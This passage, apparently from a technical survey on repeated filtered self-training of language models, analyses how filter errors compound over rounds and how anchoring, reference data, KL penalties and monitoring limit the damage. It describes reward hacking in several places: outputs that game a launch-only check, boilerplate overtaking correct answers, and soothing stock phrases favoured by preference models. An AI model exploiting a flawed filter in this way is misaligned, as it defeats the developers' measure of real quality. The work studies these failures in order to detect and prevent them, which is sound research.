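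The second network was SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that Yi and colleagues first trained to summarize news articles, using 12.5% of the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then stabilized, while the scores of an unfiltered loop fluctuated around their starting value. This result supports the predicted plateau but provides little evidence about biased filters, because the filter had access to the human references and the test used the same word-overlap measure as the filter. A summary that exploited the measure would therefore have counted as an improvement.

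### Gains that build up under a strict filter

The strongest evidence for reusing a fixed filter comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games for Godot, an open-source game engine, from a one-paragraph brief. Each game has several files that must work together, and a single faulty script can stop it from running. The filter starts each game in Godot without a display and accepts it if Godot exits normally and reports no errors loading scripts or other files.

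They first trained the model on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. For each training brief in each round, the model wrote eight candidates, and they kept at most two that launched cleanly. They added these to the reference projects and retrained from the original base model. They tested it on 25 briefs from four other families (horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games) that never appeared in training.

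| After round | Projects that launch cleanly | Projects that launch and follow the brief | Share of launching projects that follow the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 57% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 54% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 40% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 34% |

The launch rate rose in every round, and the biggest gain came in round two. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. The filter also accepted more projects as the model improved, from 67 in round one to 123 in round two and 186 in round three. To check whether quality mattered as well as quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeated round one with the same number of accepted projects, but took them from a later version of the model. The launch rate reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

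Replacing the filter with a more lenient one removed the first-round gain. The lenient check only opens the project and quits, and it passes projects even when the engine can't read their scripts. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which only 73 launched cleanly. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 67 projects that this check accepted, the same number as before, but 54 of them were broken. The resulting model's projects launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, no better than at the start. Training on extra copies of the reference projects gave a lower rate, 5.6%.

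It is less certain how far these gains represent better games. The table's third column comes from a judge model that read each project's code and brief but was not used in training. It judged that the number of working games that followed their brief nearly tripled. However, if the two rates describe the same candidates, the last column shows that a falling share of the launching projects did what the brief asked. In round three, the launch rate rose 11 points, but the rate of projects that both launched and followed the brief rose only two.

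This is the expected result of a filter that checks only whether a project launches. True quality was still rising after three rounds, so overoptimization had not begun. The slowdown suggests that it could begin if the loop continued, but three rounds are too few to tell. Zhou and colleagues also built a project to show how an output could exploit the filter. It contained one drifting object, another that follows the pointer and a set of counting variables, and they submitted it unchanged for all 25 briefs. It launched cleanly, but the judge found that it satisfied none of the briefs.

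### Which filter errors cost the most

In a single round of filtered fine-tuning, accepting a bad output does far more harm than rejecting a good one. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of both mistakes on introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset, counting a program as correct if it passed all of a problem's hidden tests. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and controlled which programs it trained on.

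They first varied precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, while keeping the problems and the total of 1,300 programs the same. Training on correct programs alone raised accuracy on 470 unseen problems by 7.39 points. The gain was 5.37 points when three quarters of the programs were correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. These gains, averaged over 23 training runs for each mixture, were nearly proportional to precision. So if a spot check finds that 80% of the accepted programs are correct, the round should give about 80% of the gain from a perfect filter.

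The next experiment compared accepting incorrect programs with rejecting correct ones, again with equal numbers of programs for every problem. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with incorrect ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.23). Withholding three quarters of each problem's correct programs lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rejecting a correct program does no harm if another correct program for the same problem replaces it, but an accepted incorrect program becomes a training example.

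The second result held partly because Zhou and colleagues had drawn 48 candidates per problem, which left enough correct ones after the withholding. A filter that rejected every solution to a problem would remove that problem from training. The experiment also covered only one round, and the training sets with withheld programs contained no incorrect programs. Over several rounds, rejecting good answers can do harm if bad ones pass more often, which is how boilerplate overtook correct answers in the three-class example. A developer should accept a high rejection rate to get a precise filter, but only if the remaining bad outputs are not of a type that passes especially easily.

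The advice also applies less well to reinforcement learning, where a rejection lowers the probability of the rejected answer instead of just leaving it out of the training data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a reinforcement-learning method, rejecting a quarter of the correct answers appeared to do at least as much damage as accepting a quarter of the incorrect ones. An error-free filter gave the model's answers to the training problems an average score of 0.61 after training with wrongful rejections, 0.63 after training with wrongful acceptances, and 0.70 after training with no filter errors. The difference on unseen problems was in the same direction but too uncertain to settle the question.

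Whether generating more candidates helps also depends on the filter's precision. With the strict filter, which required programs to pass all tests, increasing the number of candidates per problem from 8 to 32 raised accuracy by another 1.62 points. With a lenient filter, which accepted programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all of them, the increase had no measurable benefit. Eight candidates with the strict filter produced higher accuracy than 32 with the lenient one.

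### Answers accepted after many attempts

More candidates can also make the training data worse. An answer that passes on the first or second attempt is more likely to be right than one that passes after fifteen failures. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive this from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly with probability α, and the filter accepts every correct answer as well as a share ε of the wrong ones. The overall pass rate is then α + (1 − α)ε, and the probability that an accepted answer is wrong is

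(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, but it helps estimate α. If only one of N attempts passes, the pass rate is probably around 1/N, which gives an estimate for α of (1/N − ε)/(1 − ε), or zero if that is negative. If the filter accepts 5% of wrong answers, an answer that was the only one of two attempts to pass has a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 16% for one of four attempts, 37% for one of eight, and 79% for one of sixteen. At one in twenty, the filter's error rate is enough to explain the pass, so the pass is no longer evidence that the model can solve the problem.

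Rao and colleagues had people check accepted solutions to mathematics problems. When two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. The figure was 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. The risk rises with the number of attempts, but less steeply than in the calculation above. A 28% error rate at two attempts would imply that the filter accepts about 22% of wrong answers, and the formula would then predict that every answer first accepted after five or more attempts is wrong. Estimating α from one accepted answer is crude, and the share of wrong answers that pass probably differs between problems, which the formula doesn't account for.

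Judge models missed many of these errors. A judge based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model found error rates about half as high as humans did, and a 72-billion-parameter model found rates about a quarter as high. A developer who spot-checks a filter with another model may therefore badly overestimate the filter's precision.

The evidence that such errors hurt repeated training is weaker. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, drawing 16 candidates for each problem. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell slightly, from 21.5% after round one to 20.7% after round four. On Qwen3-4B, the runs with 16 candidates ended with the highest average.

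Rao and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0" to see whether the model would find solutions that matched the wrong answers. It did so for 28.1% of samples with 16 candidates and 4.3% with two. But the run with two candidates ended with lower accuracy, 12.7% compared with 19.1%, so drawing fewer candidates did not solve the problem by itself. They attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of useful training examples.

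Wrong answers also get more chances to pass the filter with each round. Suppose the model can't solve a certain problem at all, the filter accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the developer draws eight new candidates per round. The chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 8% after round one, 33% after round five and 55% after round ten. These figures assume that training doesn't make the wrong answer more common, but it probably will once the developer trains on that answer. The loop keeps retrying unsolved problems, and the hardest ones add only false positives to the training data.

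Recording how many candidates were tried for each prompt across all rounds, and how many passed, helps the developer identify rare passes. If the filter rarely accepts a wrong answer, a solution found after many attempts is valuable because it teaches the model something it could barely do. With a less reliable filter, the developer can have a person check these rare passes or leave them out until the model passes the same problem more than once. Multiple passes are reassuring only if the solutions differ, since a model can repeat the same exploit.

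### Testing a filter before reusing it

Most of this can be tested before the first round, with outputs from the starting model and some human ratings. A good first step is to try to game the filter. Zhou and colleagues call a filter gameable if an easy change to the output raises its score without changing the behavior that matters for the task. Their example is the official judge of the game benchmark, a model that scores several qualities of the running game. When an automated game builder replaced the colored rectangles in a game with free artwork and left the code alone, the art score rose to 1.8 times its previous value. Randomly chosen artwork raised the score as much as artwork selected to fit the game. The judge also gave almost identical scores when given the same image again, so consistent scores are not evidence that a filter rewards the right thing.

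For the assistant, a developer could take 200 rewrites and make edited copies of each. One copy might add a soothing stock phrase, another double the length without adding information, and a third replace specific advice with a polite refusal. The developer would then score the originals and the copies and average the change in score for each kind of edit. The developer could also submit an answer with no useful content to every prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did with their empty game.

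The tolerable bonus depends on the number of rounds. Under soft selection with many candidates, an undeserved bonus of B points multiplies a habit's odds by about e^B in each round. If 1% of rewrites have the habit at the start and the developer wants fewer than 5% to have it after five rounds, its odds can grow at most about 5.2-fold, so the bonus must stay below log(5.2)/5, or 0.33 points. Best-of-n depends on ranking, so there the developer can instead count how often an edit turns a losing candidate into the winner.

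The next step is to separate random errors from systematic ones. If the filter's verdicts on the same output vary, scoring each output ten times and averaging the scores removes most of the random error. The developer can then sort the outputs by type, for example by length, topic or tone, and compare the average scores with human ratings. If the filter scores one type higher but people don't, that type will become more common in every round. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same output needs this comparison too, using many different outputs of each type, because rescoring one output adds no information.

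Random errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with random errors in up to 15% of the verdicts came within two points of training without errors. They also cite Egashira and colleagues, who found that systematic errors can make training collapse. A filter with a higher overall error rate may therefore be the better choice for repeated use if its errors favor no particular type of output.

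The developer should then have people read a sample of the outputs the filter accepts. Accuracy on all outputs can be misleading, because a filter may correctly reject thousands of obvious failures while a substantial share of the few outputs it accepts are bad. The sample should include extra outputs from the top of the score range and from prompts where few candidates passed. If 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs contain no bad ones, the true share of bad outputs could still be as high as 3%, and with 300 it could be as high as 1%. A smaller sample of rejected outputs shows how often the filter rejects good ones. The developer can then use the pass rate of each type of output to project the mix over the planned rounds, as in the three-class example.

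For best-of-n, a developer can preview the outcome more directly, without training anything, because five rounds of best-of-4 with exact fine-tuning are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024. The developer draws 1,024 rewrites for each of 100 prompts and asks people to rate the highest-scoring rewrite among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64, the first 256 and all 1,024. The filter score can only rise as the pool grows. If the human ratings stop rising at 64, the filter will probably give gains for about three rounds. The preview takes about 100,000 rewrites and at most 500 human ratings, and it shows the kind of answer that the filter scores highest. It can't show exploits that the model would learn only by generalizing from accepted outputs, so the true limit may come sooner.

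## Tying each round to the starting model and the original data

Anchoring limits how far repeated rounds can move a model. It involves four separate choices: which weights a round starts from, which model generates the candidates, what happens to older data, and which model any KL penalty is measured against. The table shows how each anchored option affects the selection that accumulates under a fixed filter, assuming exact fine-tuning.

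| Choice | Anchored option | Effect on accumulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start of a round | Starting model instead of latest model | None |
| Source of candidates | Starting model instead of latest model | Stops it |
| Older accepted outputs | Keep them instead of replacing them | Slows it |
| Original, unfiltered data | Add some in every round | Limits it, if the share is large enough |
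| KL penalty | Measure from the starting model instead of the previous one | Limits it |

### Restarted weights and reset selection

Retraining the starting model in every round doesn't undo the selection of earlier rounds if the latest model generates the candidates, because the training data already reflect that selection. With exact fine-tuning, the new model matches the data whatever weights it began with, so five rounds of best-of-4 are still equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the soft-selection example, 69% of the rewrites accepted in round five contain the stock phrase, and a starting model that learns from those rewrites goes from 5% to 69% in one step.

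Restarting the weights does remove other damage. A model trained on top of earlier training can lose skills that the training prompts don't use, or overfit to text it has seen in several rounds. Restarting may also weaken the effect of selection somewhat in practice, since a short fine-tuning run from the starting model may not fully reproduce the habits in the data. Zelikman and colleagues' STaR loop and Zhou and colleagues' game loop both restarted the weights each round, but the improved model generated their candidates.

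*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure that separates the two effects. In each iteration, the researchers collected 2,048 best-of-32 outputs from the current model and fine-tuned it on them, which they found far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint. When they combined this with methods against forgetting, they fine-tuned the starting checkpoint on the best-of-32 outputs collected across the iterations. In the idealized loop, outputs selected in the second iteration are equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the starting model. The restarted checkpoint therefore learns from the results of the earlier iterations without having gone through them itself.

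Developers can also train a different model on the selected answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta generated candidates for this kind of selection only with its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned the smaller models on the winning answers.

A developer can reset the selection itself only by drawing the candidates from the starting model again. Every round then applies the same filter to the same distribution and gets the same result. This keeps the effects of selection from accumulating across rounds, but it also gives up the main benefit of repeating the loop, which is that the candidates improve. Extra rounds only supply more data.

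### Adding reference data to every round

Ferbach and colleagues analyze a compromise. The latest model generates the candidates, but each round also trains on reference data, which can be real data or unfiltered outputs from the starting model. If s is the share of reference data, the next model is

p_{t+1}(x) = s · p_ref(x) + (1 − s) · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

where H_t(x) is the factor by which selection changes the probability of output x. Ferbach and colleagues write the shares in terms of a parameter λ, with s = 1/(1 + λ).

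The average exponentiated reward provably stays above its starting value in every round, provided that the starting model's outputs differ in reward. The guaranteed gain is s²(1 − s) times the gain guaranteed for one round without reference data, which is one eighth when half the data is reference data. The actual gain can be much larger.

Their second theorem limits the distance from the reference distribution. Selection among K candidates makes an output at most K times as probable, and mixing reduces this factor to K(1 − s), plus a fixed contribution from the reference data. If K(1 − s) is below 1, the growth dies out, and the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

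log(s / (1 − K(1 − s)))

With four candidates and 80% reference data, the limit is log 4, or 1.39 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. But the condition is demanding, because the reference share has to exceed 50% for two candidates, 75% for four and 87.5% for eight.

This threshold matters in practice for best-of-n. Suppose a developer runs best-of-4 with half reference data. Each round, selection makes the highest-scoring outputs about four times as probable and mixing halves that, so their probability still roughly doubles. After five rounds they are about 48 times as probable as at the start, compared with 1,024 times without reference data and three times with 80% reference data. If the run continues indefinitely and the filter gives no ties, 46% of the model's outputs end up at the top of the filter's range. If those are the outputs the filter overrates most, half reference data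 delays the problem and limits it to just under half of the outputs, but doesn't prevent it.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, above the same threshold, the loop converges to the same limit whatever model it starts from. They leave convergence open for soft selection with a finite number of candidates and less reference data. They also show that reference data remove the instability to small reward errors. In the earlier example, where one of two equally good answers is scored 0.01 too high, the error never shifts that answer's share by more than 0.25 percentage points with two candidates and 75% reference data.

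Ferbach and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in which rewarding a classifier's confidence had made the class proportions increasingly uneven, this time mixing in real photographs. With λ = 1/2, the photographs carried two thirds of the weight in training. The class proportions stayed roughly uniform, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of each class, so the real photographs counteracted the filter's bias, which reference data with the same bias would not have done.

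### The three-class example with an anchor

In the earlier example, correct answers passed the filter 80% of the time and boilerplate always passed, so accuracy peaked at 93% and then collapsed. Suppose instead that half of each round's training data comes unfiltered from the starting model. Accuracy reaches 68% after round one and 70% after round two, then settles at 69%. Boilerplate levels off at 5% of answers, and the remaining 26% are plain errors.

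These limits follow from a formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for soft selection with many candidates. In the limit, an output with pass probability q has its reference probability multiplied by

s / (1 − (1 − s)q/c)

where c is the average pass rate of the limiting model, here 0.63. The factor is 1.38 for correct answers, which takes them from 50% to 69%, and 2.46 for boilerplate, which takes it from 2% to 5%.

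The best share of reference data depends on how long the loop will run.

| Share of reference data | Accuracy after round 5 | Accuracy in the limit | Boilerplate in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% | 25% | 70% |
| 20% | 82% | 48% | 41% |
| 30% | 78% | 66% | 18% |
| 40% | 74% | 71% | 8% |
| 50% | 70% | 69% | 5% |

In a five-round run, every increase in the share of reference data lowers accuracy. The loop without reference data stays more accurate than the half-anchored one until round eleven, when it falls behind. Unfiltered reference data therefore lower accuracy considerably in a short run, and they help only if the developer would otherwise have missed the decline for many rounds.

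Better reference data greatly improve the tradeoff between accuracy and boilerplate. If the developer filters the starting model's outputs once and reuses them as half of every round's data, accuracy settles at 88% and boilerplate at 6%, because the filtered outputs contain far fewer errors than unfiltered ones. If the reference data are human-written answers, of which 95% are correct and none are boilerplate, accuracy settles at 97% and boilerplate disappears.

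Boilerplate disappears in the last case because the reference data never replenish it. An exploit that is missing from the reference data dies out if (1 − s) times its pass rate is less than the model's average pass rate. In this example, a reference share of slightly more than a fifth is enough. A developer could reuse the same human-written answers every round, but heavy repetition has risks. In Zhou and colleagues' game experiment, training on extra copies of the reference projects lowered the launch rate.

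The assistant's unfiltered reference data should be the starting model's rewrites rather than its first drafts. The drafts often comply with harmful requests, and mixing them in would teach the assistant to comply again.

### Keeping the data from earlier rounds

A developer can also keep the accepted outputs from all earlier rounds and add the new ones. If every round contributes equally, the tenth round supplies a tenth of the data, so each new selection has less influence than the last. In the three-class example, with no unfiltered data, the model is 91% accurate after round ten, and 7% of its answers are boilerplate. When each round's data replace the last, the figures are 73% and 27%. Boilerplate still grows when the data accumulate, but too slowly to overtake correct answers in any realistic number of rounds. Real improvements from later rounds also reach the model more slowly.

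The best-known evidence for accumulation comes from loops without a filter. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In each round, they generated a new dataset as large as the original and trained a newly initialized model. The error on test stories rose from round to round when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they added the new data to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

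Every model in these experiments began with fresh weights, so the degradation must have come through the data. In a control experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues enlarged the synthetic dataset in step with the accumulated one but left out the older data. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between replacing and accumulating it. Accumulation also does better in a linear regression model, where the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the last. When the data accumulates, round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first term.

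Accumulation did not fully protect every kind of model. For a variational autoencoder, an image generator trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose with each round, though much more slowly than without accumulation. The accumulated runs kept major features such as apparent gender but seemed to lose smaller details such as glasses. These results concern the random errors of unfiltered self-training, so they don't show whether accumulation prevents a filter's mistakes from compounding.

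Meta's developers trained a series of Llama 2 chat models, V1 to V5, on best-of-n answers. Up to V3, they used only answers from the previous version. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The developers then added top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds to the training data.

*Llama 2* reports that this considerably improved performance and restored the lost abilities, but it gives no figures, and the developers noticed the rhyming problem by reading sample outputs. The paper also says that each new version started from the base model, so restarting from it had not prevented the loss. The filter changed over time because the developers always used their best current reward model, trained on new human judgments. The episode is therefore evidence about discarding old data more than about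 overoptimization.

When a developer reuses data from earlier rounds, taking a fixed quota from each round keeps the older outputs represented. Ranking the pooled outputs from all rounds with a fixed filter and keeping the best would mostly select recent ones, since those already score highest.

More recent work combines several anchors. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds each round's data to all earlier verified data, including an initial set that can be human-written, and restarts fine-tuning from the same base model each round. A strong, verified labeler writes the answers to the new prompts, so each round also brings in outside information, and any success can't be credited to anchoring alone.

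*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping a core of human data in every round and capping the synthetic share at a safe level, which depends on the task. It also advises freezing one human-trained model when several models train on each other's outputs. In a filtered loop, the filter is the obvious model to freeze. Freezing it keeps its standard from drifting as the assistant changes, but also preserves its mistakes, which the assistant can exploit in every later round.

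### Where the KL penalty points

Some loops use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead of plain fine-tuning. With a penalty of weight w, a fully optimized round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/w), up to a constant, as in the comparison with soft selection. Suppose the filter stays fixed. If the reference is the previous model, t rounds multiply the starting model's probabilities by e^(tr/w), again up to a constant. If the reference is always the starting model, every round has the same optimum, so rounds after the first add nothing.

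When w = 1 and the stock phrase gets an undeserved bonus of 0.75 points, a penalty measured from the starting model holds the phrase at 10% of rewrites, however many rounds follow. A penalty of the same size measured from the previous model lets it reach 69% after five rounds. If the penalty is split equally between the two models, the phrase levels off at 19%, the same share as after two ordinary rounds. The setting is easy to get wrong, because training code that copies its reference model from the current checkpoint at the start of each run will change the reference every round.

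The size of the penalty matters as much as its direction. In the later Llama 2 versions, Meta's developers added a reinforcement-learning stage that penalized the model for diverging from what they call the original policy. The penalty's weight was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If training ran to the optimum, a weight of 0.01 would allow as much selection as a hundred rounds of soft selection. The developers trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. These limits may have restrained the models more than the penalty did.

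In the three-class example, a well-chosen penalty does better than mixing in unfiltered data. With the logarithm of the pass probability as the reward and w = 1/2, the loop stays at the two-round result of 93% accuracy. Mixing in the starting model's outputs never settles above about 71%, because it puts plain errors back into the training data. The penalty only limits how strongly selection can act. But choosing w is as hard as choosing when to stop. With w = 1/10, the loop would settle at the much worse ten-round result.

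### What anchoring can't do

The main objection to anchoring is that it limits good changes along with bad ones. If half the training data comes from a starting model that is right half the time, even a perfect filter can't raise accuracy above 75%. The problem is worst for a weak starting model, which has the most to gain from self-training. Using reference data from a better source raises the limit, but then part of the improvement comes from that source and not from self-training.

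Anchoring also restores diversity only in part. With a reference share s, every output keeps at least s times its reference probability. If half the training data were reference data, a style that occurs in 1% of the reference data and always fails the filter would fall to 0.5% rather than disappear. If the reference data come from the starting model, they can't restore anything that model had already lost.

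*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* tries to preserve diversity without real data by choosing at random among several rewards. On CIFAR-10, each reward favored a different class. The entropy of the class proportions, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the classes, fell to 0.03 nats with one reward but was 1.69 with five. A perfectly even spread would give 2.30 over all ten classes and 1.61 over only five, so most of the preserved diversity probably reflects the five classes that the researchers chose to reward.

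The same paper tested a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds with two rewards that favored different answer lengths. Answer lengths stayed more varied when the two target lengths were farther apart. Neither experiment shows that using several rewards protects against a mistake they share. If two preference models both overrate soothing stock phrases, alternating between them still rewards those phrases every time.

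Reference data also can't guarantee improvement when part of the selection favors worse outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a loop in which some of the people choosing outputs deliberately work against the other users' preferences. The paper's lower bound on the average exponentiated reward stays above the starting value if the two groups' exponentiated rewards are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the bound falls below the starting value and no longer rules out a decline. The decline it allows is proportional to the fraction of hostile choices and inversely proportional to the share of reference data. Raising that share from 10% to 50% would make the allowed decline five times smaller, other things being equal, but the hostile choices would still influence every round.

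## Measuring each round, finding the cause of a decline and deciding when to stop

Even an anchored loop can continue past its best round, and a developer can't tell from the filter's score when that happens. The developer needs at least one measurement that the filter doesn't influence, repeated in the same way after every round. Several measurements that take less work help to explain a decline, because a self-trained model can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the filter's errors.

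### What to record

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter score | Average score or pass rate, on training prompts and on held-out prompts | Whether training is doing what the filter rewards |
| True quality | Human ratings or another trusted check on a fixed set of held-out prompts | Whether the model is really improving |
| KL divergence | Estimate from sampled outputs, always relative to the starting model | How far the outputs have moved in total |
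| Diversity | Differences among many answers to the same prompt | Whether the model is settling on one kind of answer |
| Success within k attempts | Share of prompts with at least one good answer among k | Whether the model can still produce answers that it no longer prefers |
| Answer length | Average length of accepted and of rejected outputs | A common and cheaply detected form of drift |

The held-out prompts should be the same in every round, and neither the model nor the filter should have trained on them. After each round, the developer has the model answer the prompts, mixes the new answers with those from the best earlier round, and has raters score them all without knowing which round each came from. Rating the old answers again keeps changes in the raters' standards from distorting the comparison, like the one that made Bai and colleagues' comparison model look less harmless.

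Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured diversity in *Progress or Regress?* by sampling 50 answers per problem. They counted the distinct sequences of one to five words, compared the answers' meanings using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and, for mathematics, calculated the share of equations that were distinct. They measured correct and incorrect answers separately so that a drop in the number of errors could not be mistaken for a loss of variety.

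Success within k attempts can fall while accuracy on one attempt rises. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half the time. Its accuracy is 50% on one attempt and over 99% within eight. After training, it might solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, which gives 60% on both measures. The next round then has no good answers to train on for those 40. If c of N sampled answers to a problem are good, the chance that k of them drawn at random include a good one is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The trusted check should determine which answers are good, because a filter that accepts some wrong answers is likely to accept one when k is large.

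A developer can also preview the next model's behavior by rating a sample of the accepted outputs before training on them. If the accepted outputs are longer than the rejected ones, or contain more soothing stock phrases, the next model's answers will probably be longer or more soothing too.

### Why the pass rate hides the turn

In the three-class example, correct answers pass the filter 80% of the time and boilerplate always passes. By round three, plain errors have almost disappeared, and the pass rate is close to

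0.80 + 0.20 × (share of boilerplate)

Every point of accuracy lost to boilerplate therefore adds 0.2 points to the pass rate, which keeps rising after accuracy has peaked.

In the idealized loop, selection cannot lower the pass rate, and the KL divergence keeps growing. The pass rate's slower rise after round two is only a weak sign of trouble, because a filter score also levels off when the model has learned all it can from the filter, and quality may then stay level too.

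### How many labels a round needs

The number of labels depends on the smallest decline that the developer wants to catch. To compare two rounds with accuracies p₁ and p₂, using separate samples, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each round needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 labels per round. A fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 200, while a fall to 88% takes about 3,800. With 100 labels per round, the test would miss the fall from 90% to 85% four times out of five.

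Using the same prompts in both rounds usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because hard prompts are hard for both models. Suppose 8% of prompts go from a good answer to a bad one and 3% go the other way. The net fall is again five points, but about 340 prompts are now enough. The developer has to rate both models' answers to each prompt, but can reuse ratings of the older answers if the raters' standards haven't changed.

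The chance of detecting a decline depends on which rounds are compared, as well as on the sample size. In the three-class example, accuracy falls by 0.2 points in round three, 1.5 in round four and 2.0 in round five. With 680 labels per round, a developer who compares each round with the previous one has only a 23% chance of detecting the decline in round five. Comparing round five with round two, the best so far, raises the chance to 66%, and comparing round six with round two raises it to 96%.

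Counting a known bad habit can reveal a decline with fewer labels than measuring overall accuracy. Boilerplate rises from 5.8% of answers in round two to 10.9% in round five. A developer can detect that rise with about 460 labels per round, compared with about 940 for the matching fall in accuracy. If a simple text search can find the habit, the developer can count it in thousands of outputs with little effort. This only works for habits that someone has already noticed, so it can't replace the overall ratings.

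### When the trained score itself collapses

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a decline that differs from overoptimization because the score used for training itself fell. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that generates new outputs for every update. Programs received a reward of 1 if they passed an automatic grader and 0 otherwise. The main runs consisted of ten "campaigns" of 20 updates each, and each campaign continued from the one before.

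In one longer diagnostic run, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200. The pass rate was also the reward, so a faulty grader isn't needed to explain the fall. At least in the idealized loop, selecting with a fixed filter can only raise the filter score on the training prompts, so a lasting drop in that score points to the training procedure. The result is still relevant to filtered self-training. Rejected programs received zero reward and Lin's version of REINFORCE subtracted no baseline, so the model should have learned only from accepted programs, as it would in a long series of tiny rounds.

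Lin believes that the model narrowed onto brittle patterns and lost its broader programming ability. The experiments tracked only the pass rate during training, so they don't test this explanation directly. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. In three campaigns of 50 updates with a penalty of 0.05, the pass rate peaked at 94% to 100% and ended at 7% to 10%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new campaign to the degraded model left by the last one. This can't explain the first campaign, which had no degraded predecessor and still ended at 7%.

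Lin also tested two remedies in the main runs. The first was early stopping, which started each campaign from the previous campaign's checkpoint with the highest pass rate and ended it about three updates after the point where the previous campaign had peaked. The second was GRPO, a variant of the training method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The table gives the 7B model's pass rate at the end of the ten campaigns.

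| Method | Final pass rate | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Both remedies roughly doubled the average final pass rate, but with so few runs the intervals overlap. The untrained 7B model scored 25% in a related comparison, so the remedies seem to have limited the damage without clearly improving the model. The size of the damage also depended on the test. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the 7B model averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same sets.

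The 3B model was more fragile and ended at 4.9% with REINFORCE, 6.8% with GRPO and 8.2% with early stopping. It did best, at 9.5%, with a controller that evaluated each campaign afterward and could shorten the next one.

GRPO raised the final scores but did not prevent the drops within campaigns. The pass rate fell by an average of 17.6 points from its peak to the end of a campaign under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. Random variation probably accounts for part of both drops. If each reading had a standard error of 4 points, the highest of 20 readings would average about 7.5 points above the true rate even if the model never changed. Picking the highest reading may also explain why early stopping looked better in simulation than in use. When Lin applied a stopping rule to the records of finished REINFORCE runs and counted the highest reading before the stop, the average was 34.2%, compared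 with 22.2% for real early stopping.

One run that combined GRPO with early stopping had a pass rate of 33% to 34% after its eighth and ninth campaigns, then finished the tenth at zero. A developer who had kept the ninth checkpoint would have lost almost nothing. On average, 78% of a campaign's drop came in a single update, so a model can also collapse within one round of fine-tuning. Saving several checkpoints during each round lets a developer return to one from before the drop.

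### Overfitting, repeated solutions and lost diversity

A model can also fit its training problems so closely that it does worse on new ones. When Singh and colleagues ran their self-training loop on Google's PaLM 2 models in 2023, performance on the training problems rose steadily in every round, but accuracy on new problems from the APPS programming set fell in the second round. They suspected overfitting, because the programming set had less than a third as many problems as the mathematics set. In mathematics, test accuracy kept rising, though only slightly after the first round.

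Retraining the base model from scratch in every round did not prevent the decline, but it preserved more general skill than continuing from the latest model. The two approaches had similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting gave substantially better accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test.

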